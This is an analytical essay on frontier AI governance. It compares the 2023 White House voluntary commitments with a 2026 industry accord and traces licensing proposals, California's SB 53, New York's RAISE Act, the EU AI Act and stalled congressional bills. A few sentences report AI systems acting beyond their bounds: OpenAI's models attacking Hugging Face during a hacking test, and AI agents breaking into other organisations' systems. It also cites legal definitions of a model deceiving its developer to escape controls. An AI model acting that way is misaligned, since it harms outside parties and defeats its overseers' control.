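Supporters and critics disagreed less than might be expected. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation will need support from binding enforcement or federal oversight. Even two of the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

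### Who oversees the accord

Trump said at the signing that he would soon name somebody to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, named for Trump's preferred term for AI. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

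*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also names the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks as members, bringing the total to eight. The task force is therefore probably what became of the promised committee, though it is made up of government insiders and is not an independent board. It must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's responsibilities.

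The force has no budget and no authority from Congress. Ferguson's legal powers belong to the FTC, which he leads and which is investigating two of the companies the force is supposed to work with. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. In mid-October the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Without legal powers of its own, the force would have to rely on other agencies to punish such a failure.

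The accord got its first deadlines in December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* on 6 December that the six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. No audit under the accord had appeared by then.

### How the two pledges compare

Wang and colleagues ended their study of the 2023 commitments by recommending that future pledges be precise, target the right companies and let the public verify compliance.

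The 2026 accord is more precise about who must do the checking. It is clear whether a company has an outside auditor and a board committee, whereas nobody can say what would count as failing to advance privacy. The accord is much less precise about what counts as safe. The auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so it could pass its audit with weak controls that work as designed. The control standards due in January could fix this if they set a minimum that every company has to meet.

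The accord is also better targeted in some respects. The 2023 commitments applied the same list to very different companies, including some that had little content to watermark. In its September 2023 text, the White House recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, but it did not specify which promises applied to which role. The accord concentrates on companies that train and deploy frontier models, and adds xAI. But it lacks Microsoft and Amazon, which is a serious gap because both build their own models and sell other developers' models through their cloud services. No European company signed either, and none had been asked to.

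The accord is a step backward on public verification. The 2023 commitments at least included a promise to publish safety reports, so researchers could see that several companies had fallen short. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's own directors. After the December deadline, anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors, but none has promised to publish the findings.

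## Whether the pledges delayed or prepared binding rules

Neither White House pledge legally displaced any law. Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or an agency rule made under one. A company's promise has no such effect, so any state could have regulated the 2023 signatories the day after they signed. Critics who say that the pledges delayed regulation mean that the promises reduced the political pressure on legislators to act. That effect is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the pledges.

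### The licensing proposals of 2023

The most ambitious proposal of 2023 was to license developers. On 16 May, two months before the first pledge, Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records. Altman's first recommendation was a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also recommended independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself. Montgomery disagreed with the licensing approach and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

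The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, announced a legislative framework on 8 September, seven weeks after the pledge. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit applicants. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), the licence requirement would cover models like GPT-4 and "high risk" uses such as face recognition. Applicants would have to test their models for potential harm before deployment and disclose problems that appeared afterwards. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, listed five pillars of the framework, including licensing and legal accountability for harm.

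The framework was an outline, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year (Inside Privacy, *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation*, 2023). Congress never passed a licensing law. In May 2024 a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a road map for AI (Michigan Public, *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence*, 2024). Its main request was $32 billion in emergency spending on AI over three years (Jalonick, *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, 2024). The group left Senate committees to draft safeguards.

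Altman had changed his mind by May 2025. He told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had backed licensing on the day of the 2023 pledge, also urged senators to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

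Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill, S. 2938, that comes close to licensing. It would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems, and would bar developers from deploying them unless they took part. A year later the two senators were still asking for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

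### The argument that the pledges delayed a law

The displacement argument needs three premises:

1. A binding rule was within reach in 2023.
2. People used the pledges as a reason not to adopt one.
3. The pledges' undemanding wording became the baseline for later laws.

A licensing law was probably out of reach in 2023, with or without the pledges. There is some evidence to the contrary, since the head of the best-known AI company had asked for binding rules and senators from both parties agreed with him. But the senators had no bill text, and most Senate legislation needs 60 votes. Congress also passed nothing in 2026, when it was under more pressure because AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about existential risk. A modest duty to report safety tests was more realistic, and the Biden administration imposed one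 in autumn 2023.

There is little evidence that anyone used the 2023 commitments to argue against a law. The White House didn't present them as a reason not to legislate, since its introduction to the list called for new laws. The best evidence that the pledges displaced legislation would be a company or legislator opposing a particular bill on the grounds that the companies had already made the commitments.

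In August 2025, when California was considering a frontier safety law, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both arrangements were voluntary, but they were newer than the 2023 commitments, and California passed its law anyway.

The argument that voluntary pledges delay binding rules fits the 2026 accord better than the 2023 commitments. Biden promised legislation alongside the 2023 commitments, whereas President Trump praised self-policing and rejected new guardrails on the day he signed the accord. This is direct evidence that Trump preferred a pledge to regulation, but it doesn't show that the pledge changed anyone's vote.

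### The argument that the pledges were a bridge

Supporters of the 2023 commitments saw them as preparation for binding rules. Paul Scharre of CNAS called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. In the White House fact sheet reproduced by AGORA, the administration said it was already developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national security, to make developers report to the government when they trained very powerful models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Developers had to report their red-teaming results and how they protected their model weights, the subjects of commitments 1 and 3. A promise had become a binding rule in just over three months, though developers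 had to inform only the government, not the public. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Congress never passed the promised legislation.

Another voluntary pledge had more lasting influence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, nine of them White House signatories, made two promises that the 2023 commitments do not contain. They agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, which would define when a risk became intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

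California turned the idea of a published framework into law. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the same 10^26 threshold. The law makes a company's own promises enforceable in four steps:

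1. The company must write and publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, guards unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators.
2. It must follow that framework.
3. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or its compliance with the framework.
4. If it breaks any of these duties, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

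A company's framework might say that outside experts will test whether every new frontier model can help with biological weapons. If the company then released a model without that test, the FTC would have to build a deception case under the 2023 commitments, while California's attorney general would only have to show that the company didn't follow its framework.

The company still chooses most of what it promises in the framework. It can weaken the text later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore has the same gap as commitment 1, with no general rule about which test results should stop a release.

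This gives some support to the third premise of the displacement argument, but the low baseline has a more direct explanation. In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier safety, and Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them. After the veto, state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 as a milder bill.

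OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, which exposed another limit. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the attack fits none of these definitions.

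New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to the California law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

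The bridge argument is right that voluntary practice supplied much of the content of these laws. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did. Legislators could copy existing practices, and companies had less reason to call them impossible. But that content came mainly from the Seoul frameworks and the companies' own safety policies. The 2023 commitments contributed more general ideas, such as testing before release and reporting the results.

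### What Europe shows about codes and laws

The EU has pursued voluntary codes and binding law at the same time. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House pledges. In November 2023, with negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed governing the most general models through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. This open attempt to replace binding duties with self-regulation failed. The final Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

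Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A month earlier the Commission had published a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show its compliance with the Act in some other way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has sought to delay other parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses, but not these duties.

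Voluntary codes don't always crowd out laws. But Europe's code came after the Act and gets its practical force from that law, whereas the White House asked for promises with no statute behind them. The European case is therefore weak evidence about whether a pledge helps or hinders a legislature that hasn't yet decided to act.

### Whether any of the 2023 commitments have expired

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. SB 53 and the EU Act are the obvious candidates for such regulations. California's separate AI Transparency Act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden markers and offer a free detection tool. Its start date was 2 August 2026.

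| Commitment | California law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Partly: catastrophic risks only | Largely, for the most powerful models |
| 2. Information sharing | Partly: incident reports to the state | Partly: incident reports to regulators |
| 3. Security of model weights | Largely, through the published framework | Largely |
| 4. Bounties for outside reports | No | No |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | Largely | Largely |
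| 6. Public reporting | Largely, but not on fairness and bias | Partly: most documents go to regulators and business customers |
| 7. Research on societal risks | No | No |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | No | No |

None of the commitments appears to have lapsed, because the clause treats them as one set and these laws leave out much of it. The surrounding text also describes the Biden administration's plans for national legislation, which suggests that the drafters had federal rules in mind.

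A company could defend a looser reading, in which any government's law counts and each commitment expires separately. Commitments 3 and 5, and most of 6, would then have lapsed for the largest developers, almost certainly including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They would still apply to a signatory like Palantir, which isn't known to train models large enough for SB 53 to cover. Commitments 4, 7 and 8 would remain in effect for every signatory. The choice of reading could matter in an FTC deception case, because a company might argue that its promise had already ended.

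### Congress and the second pledge

Much of the federal debate since 2025 has been about stopping state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Two months later Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a "light-touch" framework that would "prevent burdensome state AI regulations" and let companies seek two-year waivers from federal regulations, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal them.

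In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise in the House that paired federal safety duties with a three-year preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

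The sponsors returned on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's narrower preemption.

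Senate negotiators went further in September, when Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were discussing a bill for the most advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

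The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This would be weaker than licensing, because a developer could go ahead unless the government stopped it. The draft would override state AI laws, but the senators had not published any text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether SB 53 would survive. The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

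By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement, any markup (the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill) would have to wait for the "lame duck" period between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). John Kennedy, a Republican senator whose narrower bill would require a company-controlled "kill switch", had already said that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably during the lame duck too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

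On 29 September, the day Trump and the companies signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would create an AI safety board. A single senator can block such a request, and Warner's office told Belmore that Cruz objected (*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The Senate never voted on the bill, so we don't know how many senators supported it.

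Despite the coincidence, the dates are mostly evidence against political displacement. Everett and Gold published their report of the stalled talks before dawn that day. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that his chamber would not act before the election, as Solender reported. The accord could have caused the earlier deadlock only if senators knew it was coming and held back. Cruz objected on the day of the accord, but he had favoured light regulation for at least a year. To show that the accord influenced him, critics would need further evidence, such as a statement from him or signs that he had been willing to let the bill pass.

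The same caution applies to the argument that the pledges prepared the way for binding rules. SB 53 followed the 2023 commitments by two years, but the order would be the same if California had acted only because Congress had not. The timing therefore doesn't show what legislators would have done without the pledges.

Congress had still passed no binding rule for frontier models by early December. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced twelve bills on 18 November, but its Democrats boycotted the session, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican News* (2026). The boycott was a poor sign for a safety bill that Cruz had said needed bipartisan agreement. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*,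 expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
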